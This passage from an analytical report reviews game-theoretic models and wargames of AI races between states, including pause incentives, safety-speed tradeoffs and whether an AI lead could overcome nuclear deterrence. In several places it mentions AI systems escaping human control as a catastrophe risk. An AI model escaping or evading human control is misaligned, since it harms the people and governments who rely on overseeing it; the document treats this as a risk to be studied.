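The two motives lead to different behaviour once a rival has credibly stopped. In the illustration, a state with a *k* of zero that races alone expects a payoff of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1. This sum leaves out the harm of domination, because a rival that has stopped cannot win. A state that fears its rival's AI may have good reason to race while the rival is racing, but not once the rival stops, however great that harm would have been. A state with a *k* above 0.33 keeps racing, because it now has a clear chance to get ahead.

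This makes a government's response to a rival's pause much better evidence of its motives than its behaviour during a race. The test works only if the government believes the pause is real. In the illustration, a fearful state needs to be only 37% confident of that, but it would need more confidence if domination were worse.

The test also fails if the country's own gains would justify the risk. If catastrophe is a loss of 100, racing alone is worthwhile at a *k* of zero when winning is worth more than about 11.1. A government that expected AI to halve its people's death rate might value winning that highly. It would then race even without a rival, as Jones's planner does.

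A state can also still fear a rival that has halted its AI programme, since the rival might have nuclear missiles or a large army. Suppose these create an expected loss of 12 that winning the AI race would remove. Winning is then worth 13 instead of 1, and the state races out of fear even though the rival has stopped. To isolate intrinsic concern, a researcher would need a case where the rival had stopped and posed no other serious threat that a lead in AI could remove. Such cases may be rare between great powers.

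The test would also miss some forms of intrinsic concern. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a government that hated being behind but took no pleasure in being ahead would have no extra reason to exploit a rival's restraint. At a *k* of 1, it would stop racing if it were about 70% confident that its rival would stop too. A government that keeps racing against a harmless rival wants to be ahead, which is only one way of caring about position.

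Even without fearing domination or seeking status, a government could race because it believes that the race will happen anyway and that its country's programme may be safer than the rival's. Jones told Gilson that AI companies are in "a classic prisoner's dilemma", and described each one as reasoning this way. If the rival's programme were much more likely to end in catastrophe, trying to finish first could reduce the total risk. But this reason, too, no longer applies if the rival stops.

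### How bad is defeat compared with catastrophe?

The results depend heavily on the assumption that domination is a loss of 30 when catastrophe is a loss of 100. The table varies the loss from domination and keeps everything else in the illustration the same.

| Cost of domination | Confidence needed to pause when *k* is zero | *k* above which a state races against a stopped rival |
|---|---|---|
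| 10 | None | 0.92 |
| 30 | 37% | 0.33 |
| 60 | 69% | 0.17 |
| 100 | 82% | 0.10 |

If being dominated by a rival counts as a loss of 10, a state that cares only about absolute gains pauses whatever its rival does. If domination is as bad as catastrophe, the same state pauses only if it is at least 82% sure that its rival will too. Leaders might consider defeat worse than their citizens would, because a regime that expects a victorious rival to overthrow it would lose nearly everything in either a defeat or a catastrophe. Whether a lead in AI would make such domination possible is a separate question.

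The last column falls because the formula counts the loser's suffering as part of the winner's lead. When domination leaves the rival 100 worse off, the winner finishes 101 ahead. This is a doubtful measure of prestige, since a country does not obviously win more admiration by treating a defeated rival worse. A state that wanted only to finish first would be equally satisfied in every row, so the column probably exaggerates how easily a desire for status would overturn a pause.

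*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) uses a simple model to ask when states would keep an agreement to limit AI. In the model, continued cooperation is worth 1, victory is worth 1.5, and defeat and catastrophe are worth zero. With a 10% chance of catastrophe in an open race, a state gains by breaking the agreement only if it is more than 74% likely to win the race that follows.

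Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, and that allowing for this could make cheating more tempting. If defeat were worth 0.5 in their model instead of zero, a 61% chance of winning would be enough to justify cheating. A state that cheats in their model starts a race it might lose, so a milder defeat reduces what it risks by cheating. In the illustration, a milder defeat instead makes a state more willing to pause, because a state that races alone there loses only through a catastrophe, and the milder defeat makes it less afraid of falling behind.

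In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) value a safe victory at 1 and a safe defeat at no less than zero, but allow the harm from a catastrophe to exceed 1. Their model can therefore represent a government that thinks losing control of AI would be far worse than losing to a rival. They conclude that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve both states' interests if that harm is great enough.

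*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) likewise argues that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. It quotes the political scientist Nathan Sears, who pointed out that no state can survive the end of humanity, so a threat to humanity is also a threat to national survival. Sears's point, like Waltz's assumption that states want above all to survive, establishes only that extinction would be terrible, and a government's choice also depends on how likely extinction is. In the illustration, if racing alone carried less than about a 1% chance of catastrophe, a state with no concern for relative gains (a *k* of zero) would race even if its rival stopped, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

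### If the harm is unequal

Human extinction would end both countries, but a lesser disaster, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack that spread out of control, could hurt one much more than the other. A government that cares about relative gains would therefore compare its losses from such a disaster with its rival's, just as it compares their gains from AI.

In the earlier example of a single programme, success gives the state 1 and a lead of 2, and a catastrophe costs it 100. If the rival would lose 110, a government with a *k* of 1 accepts a risk of 3.2%, slightly more than the 2.9% it accepts when the harm is equal. If the rival would lose only 90, it accepts 2.7%. The differences are much larger at a *k* of 9. The government then accepts a 66% risk if the rival would lose 110, because losing less than the rival makes up for most of its own loss, but only 9% if the rival would lose 90.

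In this example, concern for relative position raises the acceptable risk above 1% even when a government expects to suffer more than its rival, though the increase is smaller than when it expects equal harm to both. This concern is most dangerous when a government thinks it could withstand a disaster better than its rival, whether or not it is right. For moderate values of *k*, small differences in harm have little effect.

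### If nobody knows the probabilities

The formulas also assume that a government knows how likely a catastrophe is. Roussel and colleagues use a 15% risk for a state that races, based on surveys of AI researchers, and stress that such surveys are very uncertain. Aarne and Petrie use at least 10%. They start from a 2023 survey in which the median researcher estimated at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and argue that the risk would be higher if countries failed to coordinate.

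A government that averages its estimates can still use the formula. If it thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, it should act as though the risk were 10%. But modest changes in the estimate greatly affect what we would infer about its motives. In the single-programme example, a government that knowingly accepts a 5% risk must have a *k* of at least 2.1 if nothing else explains its choice. The minimum rises to 5.1 for a 10% risk and 8.3 for a 15% risk.

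*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that under Knightian uncertainty, when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the leading developer cannot dismiss the possibility of existential disaster, so the threat of liability could deter it from deploying an unsafe system. Planning for the worst gives governments less guidance, because if the rival may race, the worst possible outcome is a catastrophe whether a government races or pauses. A government that fears defeat can also justify racing as planning for the worst.

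Roussel and colleagues assume that both states know how much harm a catastrophe would do, and suggest that later work should allow each state its own beliefs. Those beliefs may depend on what a government wants. A government eager to lead has a motive to believe reassuring estimates, and might sincerely put the risk of catastrophe at 0.5%. It would then run a programme that others think has a 15% chance of catastrophe, and could defend the decision entirely by its own country's gains. An observer who saw only the decision could not distinguish this government from one that believed the 15% estimate and had a very large *k*. The observer would learn more if the government's risk estimate fell each time its rival caught up, with no new evidence about safety.

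## What do models and simulations of AI races between states find?

The two-state game in the last section gave each state only two choices and used invented payoffs. Researchers have built more detailed models, in which states can trade a little safety for a little speed, start from unequal positions, or be unsure how far ahead a rival is. In these models, states generally take more risk the more they mind a rival winning. The results differ on whether a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one, and whether it helps if rivals know each other's progress. Nobody can yet test the models against a completed race to advanced AI, so these differences reflect the models' assumptions.

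### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the model that several later ones build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of working and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

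In the model, a team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, while at 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Enmity cannot go above 1, so the model leaves out governments that would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win.

The table applies their formulas to two teams, with the gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams set equal to the advantage a team gets by dropping all its precautions.

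| What the teams know | Risk of disaster at enmity 1 | Risk of disaster at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Halving enmity reduces the risk in every row and eliminates it in the first. Adding teams usually increases the risk. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the risk in the first row rises from 50% to 80%.

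Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', because they then have less reason to take risks. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its rival is close has a reason to cut precautions to stay ahead.

### How much a small lead matters

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allowed for luck. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. In their formula, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is 5, and an 88% chance when it is 20.

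More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners then raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart, so both can be careful, or that they are close, so both may drop their precautions. The second effect is stronger in a very decisive race, but the first is stronger in a less decisive one, because cutting corners then achieves little even for close rivals. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous above it.

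Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness tends to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much an extra year of effort would achieve. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and the American government was spending heavily. If AI follows the same path, openness between the United States and China would help most early on and could become harmful late in the race, though neither government would know exactly when that point had come.

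They illustrate the role of information with four cases. The table shows how much risk they think the trailing state took in each.

| | Close to the leader | Far behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities secret** | Low: South Africa's nuclear programme | High: the missile race of the 1950s |
| **Capabilities public** | High: the space race | Low: states that accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

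In the missile race, Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows that a government that wrongly thinks it is behind may rush. But a government can build more missiles without building them carelessly, and four cases chosen to fit the four boxes are weak evidence for the model.

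The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that risk rises when the loser can cause one too. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions, because the other's mistakes may lead to disaster anyway. This version is probably more realistic for AI, since a country that is behind still trains and runs dangerous systems. They also find that when one state is less concerned about disaster, its rival responds by taking less care.

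### Frustrated laggards and safer technology

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary paper, models a race between two states over time. In each period, each state may learn more about a technology. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states. The technology is perfectly safe at the highest level of knowledge, so the states could avoid the danger if both waited long enough.

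Victory is worth 0 in this model, disaster is worth −1, and defeat is worth −*e*, with enmity between 0 and 1. Higher enmity never reduces the risk. The effect of a gap between the states depends on how hostile they are and how capable the laggard is:

| | Laggard has little chance even if it cuts corners | Laggard has a decent chance if it cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate enmity** | It waits | It waits |
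| **High enmity** | It waits | It gambles on a risky version |

A laggard that gambles becomes more careful if it catches up, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. In that case, a close race is safer than an uneven one. If the laggard would otherwise have waited, catching up makes the race more dangerous, because both states then have a reason to deploy early. Hostility and capability can substitute for each other up to a point. A laggard with an enmity of 0.8 and a 20% chance of success is about as tempted to gamble as one with an enmity of 0.4 and a 40% chance.

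The leader may also take more risk because it sees that the laggard is about to gamble, and winning first would prevent the laggard from causing a disaster. This leader could be acting partly out of fear of the accident its rival might cause, rather than fear of what its rival would do with victory.

Making a technology safer can also increase the total danger, because states may respond by using riskier versions of it. In one modeled example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts a step ahead. When the most powerful version available carries a 21% risk of disaster, neither state deploys anything until the other state catches up, and then both choose the weaker version. With these settings, the race has about a 4% chance of ending in disaster.

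If engineers cut the risk of the powerful version to 16%, both states deploy it at once, and the chance of disaster rises to about 17%. Further cuts in its risk lower that chance, because the states are already using the riskiest version they have.

When states are more hostile to each other, safety research is less likely to backfire, because they are more willing to use the powerful version anyway. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a small safety improvement until they can offer a large one. To follow that advice, researchers would need to know roughly where the threshold lies, which nobody knows for AI.

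### When is a pause in a state's own interest?

The May 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues, which has not been through peer review, asks when a moratorium on superintelligence would suit both states. Each state either races or pauses, and five quantities determine the result:

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capability gap, Δ | How far one state is ahead |
| Winner's advantage, *W* | How much better a safe win is than a rival's safe win, from 0 to 1 |
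| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | The harm from uncontrolled AI, as a multiple of the value of a safe win |
| Technological uncertainty, σ | How far luck can outweigh a lead |
| Safety, *s* | 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, which means a 15% risk if it wins |

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. The expected value to a state with safety *s*, facing a rival with safety *r*, is

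P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

The first bracket covers what happens if the state wins, and the second what happens if its rival does. Racing raises the chance of winning, from 50% to 82% against a pausing rival if the states are equally capable and σ is 0.1.

Suppose that *W* is 1 and *C* is 5. If its rival pauses, a state expects 0.5 from pausing and 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 5), or about 0.08, from racing, so it prefers to pause. If its rival races, it expects −0.43 from pausing and −0.33 from racing, so it races too. This is a stag hunt, and a state should pause if it is at least 20% confident that its rival will. If *C* were 2, it would need to be 79% confident.

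The formulas give two thresholds for equally capable states. Above the lower one, a state pauses if its rival also pauses, and above the higher one, it pauses even if its rival races.

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Pauses if the rival pauses when *C* is above | Pauses even if the rival races when *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

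Doubling the uncertainty, σ, lowers the higher threshold far more than reducing the winner's advantage by 30% does. σ works like luck in Roussel and colleagues' formula because one state always wins, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. A σ of 0.1 is equivalent to a decisiveness of 10 in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. A state has less reason to cut corners when doing so is unlikely to change who wins.

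Defeat is worth 0 on this scale when *W* is 1, so a threshold of 1.6 for *C* means that the fall from victory to catastrophe must be at least 2.6 times as large as the fall from victory to defeat. At the higher threshold, it must be about ten times as large. So a government that considers defeat more than a tenth as bad as catastrophe will race if its rival does.

### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible outcomes into four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Trust, both may race or both may pause, depending on what each expects of the other. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races. The table gives the values of *C* that produce each world when *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1. The first column shows the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

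| Leader's chance | Preemption | Subversion | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | None | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | None | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | None | Above 3.6 |

A larger gap makes the leader more willing to pause, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard needs a higher *C* before it will pause, because cutting corners can greatly improve its poor chances. In the last row, racing against a pausing leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The total risk of catastrophe is then about 6%, compared with 15% if both states race.

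This laggard behaves differently from the one in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which gives up when it is too far behind. In that model, each risky deployment can cause a disaster, even if it has little chance of winning the race. Only the winner can cause a catastrophe in the model with four worlds, so a laggard with little chance of winning adds little risk by trying. *Safety Not Guaranteed* seems more realistic on this point, since an AI system could escape human control in a country that was never going to win.

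The Trust world also depends on the assumption that a state must either race or pause. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let states choose any level of safety, and both knew each other's capabilities, they found a single equilibrium, so expectations alone could not decide between a safe outcome and a dangerous one. The option of cutting safety slightly can also make a moratorium harder to keep. Suppose *W* is 1, *C* is 3 and the states are equally capable. Racing fully against a pausing rival is worth 0.33, less than the 0.5 from pausing. But a state that secretly accepts a 1% risk to move slightly faster gets 0.504. A rival with the same option would do the same, and each might then cut safety a little more. A moratorium may therefore need rules clear enough to identify even small breaches.

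The word "moratorium" is also a little misleading here, because if both states pause, one of them still wins safely under the formula. When they are equally capable, each therefore has a 50% chance of losing. The model describes a careful race better than it describes an agreement never to build superintelligence. A government that feared defeat might find such an agreement more attractive, since nobody would win.

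Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of catastrophe is rising. They cite open letters by AI researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. This is evidence that people worry more about losing control of AI. But the thresholds depend on both *C* and *W*, and governments may have come to expect more from winning over the same period. If 1 + *C* and *W* both doubled, no state in the model would change its choice.

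### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

A report for the research organisation RAND, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), uses a simpler model. Two countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to build artificial general intelligence gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If either accelerates, both also suffer a shared loss, *c*. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability *x*, below one-half, of finishing first.

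Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, so the country gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than the loss, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is larger, the game is a stag hunt, which is called a coordination game in the report. The report's title mentions only one of these two results. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 2.4. A shared loss of 1 then gives a prisoner's dilemma, and a shared loss of 3 gives a stag hunt.

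*The Manhattan Trap* bases its trust dilemma, or stag hunt, on the beliefs of people who favour racing, namely that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. It argues that these beliefs imply that racing is dangerous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack data centres before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also destroy the country that built it. Such a system would also give whoever controlled it enormous power at home, which could end liberal democracy in the United States even if it won the race.

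In RAND's terms, the first two dangers increase *c*, and the third reduces *A*. But belief in a decisive advantage also makes defeat worse, which widens the gap between *A* and *B*. Suppose *x* is 0.2 and losing the race is 100 worse than winning it. Accelerating alone is then worth 30, so the game is a stag hunt only if the shared cost is above 30. If a catastrophe is a loss of 100, acceleration must carry more than a 30% risk of one. If losing the race were only 30 worse than winning it, the risk would have to be above 9%.

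The game the states are playing therefore still depends on how likely war or loss of control is, and *The Manhattan Trap* takes no position on how likely loss of control is. It does give a reason to expect *A* − *B* and *c* to rise together, because an AI would be decisive only if its abilities grew very fast, which is also when developers would find it hardest to control. In RAND's model, the two are separate numbers that could take any values.

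The models also differ on whether a state will hold back when its rival is already racing. In RAND's model, the full shared cost falls on both countries as soon as one accelerates, so the second country always joins, however large *c* is, because joining doesn't add to that cost. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a careful state prevents the catastrophe if it wins, so a state will pause alone if *C* is high enough. In the two-state game of the last section, a second racer doubled the risk, which also gave a state a reason to hold back alone. RAND's assumption makes unilateral restraint least likely, and it is most realistic if one careless programme would already create almost all the danger.

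Abraham and colleagues also consider a race in which AGI may arrive in any round, and countries earn returns from ordinary AI until it does. If each country commits to one pace for the whole race, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when slower development earns more until AGI arrives than accelerating alone, and AGI is far enough away for those returns to matter. With the numbers above, a shared cost of 1, and restraint earning 0.2 more per round, mutual restraint is an equilibrium if the chance of AGI arriving in each round is 10%, but not if it is 20%.

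That advantage for restraint is doubtful, since a country that accelerates alone would normally get better products sooner. If it does, the countries must rely on the threat of retaliation to sustain restraint, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The threat works only if they each earn more from ordinary AI when both hold back than when both accelerate. It also weakens as AGI comes closer, because there may be no later round in which to retaliate.

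*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND paper (Root, 2026), adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of AI to more countries. Root concludes that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. So in this model too, a greater shared danger favours cooperation, as long as governments recognise it.

### What happens when people play the race?

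In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise, participants play governments and AI companies and decide over several rounds how to develop and regulate AI. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues reported in 2024 on what facilitators had seen in 43 games over four years. Races often made the imagined world less stable. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but struggled to make them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, since an advantage is worth less if others can steal it. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game.

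These exercises include things the models leave out, such as companies whose interests differ from their government's. Players can also invent a compromise that no modeler has listed as an option. The exercises can therefore suggest ways a race might go wrong or an agreement might fail.

These games are very weak evidence of how likely such outcomes are. The designers decide how dangerous AI is and what it can do, so when racing leads to disaster in a game, the rules are partly responsible. The findings rest largely on facilitators' experience, not on a controlled comparison. The players are not heads of government, and they lose nothing if their imaginary country is destroyed. Some may race because it is more fun, or cooperate because they came to learn about AI safety.

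Organisers of an exercise could learn more about relative gains by randomly assigning some teams to be scored only on how well their own country did, and others on how far it finished ahead of its rival. If both groups raced equally often, concern for position probably didn't drive the racing in that game. The results would still show only how people play under each scoring rule, not which goal real governments pursue.

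### Hostility and fear in one number

The formal models have a similar problem, because each represents the harm of losing with a single payoff. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that enmity may be high because two states are existing rivals or because losing would damage a state's security. They suggest that the United States would have taken less risk over the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. They are surely right, but the example doesn't separate the two reasons, because a British bomb would also have been much less dangerous to Americans than a German one. Stafford and colleagues say that enmity equally measures how desperate states are to win. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the winner's advantage likewise combines hostility, spillovers from the technology and how quickly victory brings military power.

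An example with two hypothetical governments illustrates what this conceals. Each gains 1 if it wins and loses 10 in a shared catastrophe. The first doesn't value its position in itself, but expects a victorious rival to impose a loss of 1.75 on it. The second expects no such loss, but values a lead for its own sake, with a *k* of 1. Under Grieco's formula, it values victory at 2, defeat at −1 and catastrophe at −10.

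Armstrong and colleagues measure enmity as the drop in payoff from victory to defeat divided by the drop from victory to catastrophe. This is 2.75/11 for the first government and 3/12 for the second. Both equal 0.25, so the two governments would behave identically in that model, although one is afraid and the other wants to be ahead.

The same conversion works for the model of Roussel and colleagues, where enmity equals *W*/(1 + *C*). The 2013 model could already represent a catastrophe far worse than defeat by using a low enmity, although Roussel and colleagues present their allowance for one as an advance. If the states are equally capable and σ is 0.1, a state does best to pause against a pausing rival when enmity is below about 0.39, and against a racing rival when it is below about 0.10. Both governments in the example have enmities between these values, so each would pause if it trusted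 its rival to pause and race if it did not.

The difference between seeking relative gains and seeking absolute gains would show if a rival had credibly stopped developing the technology, as in the two-state game of the last section. Most of the models leave that case out because they assume that one side or the other will eventually build it.

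## Could a lead in AI be turned into power over a rival?

On Powell's account, a state that cares only about its own gains should mind a rival's lead in AI only if the rival could use that lead to harm it without unacceptable harm to itself. The models in the last two sections assume that losing the race does some harm, but they do not include a way for the winner to inflict it. A country ahead in AI could probably hurt its rival somewhat, for example through cyberattacks, but it is much less clear that it could dominate a nuclear-armed rival.

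A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term in 2014, had in mind "complete world domination". Being much stronger than rivals may not be enough to dominate them. Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed. But those failures partly reflect how much Americans were willing to sacrifice, and a government might sacrifice more to subdue a rival it feared.

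### How a lead might become decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". He expected AI that can do AI research to produce vastly superhuman systems within about a year, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, an outline of the essay series that includes the piece. These systems would then speed up every field of science, and the country that controlled them would turn the discoveries into weapons.

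If this is right, even a short lead could matter a great deal. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade, unless countries agree to slow down. At that rate, a country one year ahead would have weapons that its rival would normally need ten years to match.

The rival would still have its nuclear weapons, so AI would also have to make those less of a threat. Aschenbrenner worried that it could. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, raises the same concern. AI might find submarines and mobile missile launchers so that an attacker could destroy them all at once, or it might make possible a missile defence that stops every missile. It might also break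 into the computers and radio links through which leaders order a launch. In Powell's model, each of these would reduce what a state loses by attacking.

### Would nuclear weapons still deter an attack?

In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would still deter an attacker that had a lead in AI. The attacker would need either a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect missile defence, and he thinks AI is unlikely to provide either.

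Extending the earlier example shows how reliable a disarming strike would have to be. Suppose again that a future worth 20 is at stake and that each side gets 10 if they stay at peace. Assume, in the attacker's favor, that it takes all 20 whenever it attacks. The attacker loses only 2 if its strike destroys every enemy nuclear weapon, but if any survive, the victim retaliates.

| Attacker's loss if the victim retaliates | Chance of complete success needed to justify attacking |
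|---|---|
| 50 | 83% |
| 100 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 99.2% |

Fearon doubts that anyone could be so confident. The attacker would have to carry out thousands of uncertain steps and could never rehearse the whole operation. If success took 1,000 independent steps, and each worked 99.9% of the time, the strike would succeed only 37% of the time. If each step worked 99.99% of the time, the strike would succeed 90% of the time, which is still too low for the second row of the table. Real plans have backups, so this calculation probably overstates the attacker's difficulty, but even an attacker with good backups would have no way to test its estimate of the odds.

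The defender can also respond by adding decoys, keeping bombers in the air, moving launchers at random and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. If its missiles can no longer get through, it can deliver nuclear weapons in other ways, such as smuggling them into the attacker's cities in advance. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

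These countermeasures take time, and a country might not have enough of it if its rival were making ten years of progress in one. However, the attacker would also need time to build sensors and missiles and to train people or robots to use them. The defender's task seems easier, because only a few of its warheads need to survive.

Rendall and colleagues cite Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who think a superintelligence would have powers traditionally ascribed to gods. On this view, asking whether it could disarm a nuclear state is like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence would hold, but it doesn't strengthen the case for racing. Fearon replies that if AI could do anything physics allows, racing to get it first would make little sense, because no safeguards would be strong enough to trust even one's own government with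 it.

### What nuclear weapons leave exposed

Nuclear weapons protect a country's most important interests better than its lesser ones. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the issue can win even if it has the weaker army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. American superiority has not noticeably helped Washington stop North Korea's weapons programme.

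A country ahead in AI could therefore hope to win mainly where its rival cared less about the outcome. Fearon allows that better targeting or cyberattacks could help the leading country defeat a state without nuclear weapons, or take marginal territory from a state that has them. China might, for example, use AI to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. That would be a serious loss for the United States, but a far smaller one than coming under foreign domination.

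The political scientist Karl Mueller, in the same collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders expect of AI, which may differ from what it can actually do. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear forces might attack the rival's data centres or put its own forces on hair-trigger alert. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even so, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

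### How long would a lead last?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether any country could get far enough ahead in AI to gain a decisive advantage over a rival. They imagine AI capability as a ladder. Such an advantage may require a lead of fifteen rungs, which a country could struggle to build, while people who favour racing seem to assume that at some rung a one-rung lead is enough.

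Catching up in AI may be easier than staying ahead. If each further improvement takes more computing power than the last, the leader slows down first. The follower can also learn from the leader's systems, for example by training its own model on their answers (distillation).

The rival might also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, the highest of which can defeat the best-resourced attacks by states. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and they could not reach level four or five with a few months of quick fixes. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner warned that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). That period has now passed. A successful theft might never become public, so an American government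 can't be sure how much of its lead it still has.

A rival that could not catch up might resort to sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to disrupt each other's projects, by cyberattack or even by force, before any of them gains a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see this as another reason to doubt that a leader could get far ahead, though they also warn that such attacks could escalate to nuclear war.

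The best reply is that AI might improve itself so fast that no thief or saboteur could keep up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that this is possible, but argue that a country has a decisive advantage only if it controls its AI, and that AI is harder to control the faster it improves. *The Manhattan Trap* also made this argument. The difficulty of control makes a decisive advantage a less attractive goal, though not an impossible one.

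### What a gap between American and Chinese models shows

Mueller calls the United States the global leader in frontier AI models. Analysts usually measure such a lead by comparing test scores or counting the months a Chinese model takes to match an American one, but neither measure translates directly into military power.

How much a gap of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose China is six months behind the United States. If capability doubles every two years, Chinese systems would have 84% of the capability of American ones, but if it doubles every month, they would have less than 2%. A gap that stayed at six months could become much more dangerous if AI began to speed up its own development.

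AI capability scores are not very reliable. Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong, and public comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. Even an accurate score would not show how many copies of a model a country has the chips to run, or whether its armed forces know how to use them.

Turning a better model into better weapons also takes time. If factories and training take three years however good the design is, a country with a six-month lead in models gets its new weapon in three years, and its rival gets one six months later. Fearon suggests that the largest military benefit may go to whichever country best uses AI to reform its defence industry, and such reform depends heavily on politics and organisation. Mueller suggests that China might even be content to let the United States develop AGI first if it expected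 to copy the technology and put it to better use.

The size of the gap in scores between two countries' AI systems is weak evidence of whether either country could threaten the other. A better warning sign would be a gap that is growing quickly while the leader is fielding new weapons.

### Does racing still pay?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use simple payoffs to show how these doubts affect the case for racing. The table gives the payoff to the state choosing between the rows. The first number in a cell is the payoff according to people who favour racing, and the number after an arrow is Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision.

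| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 → 3 | 2 → 1 |

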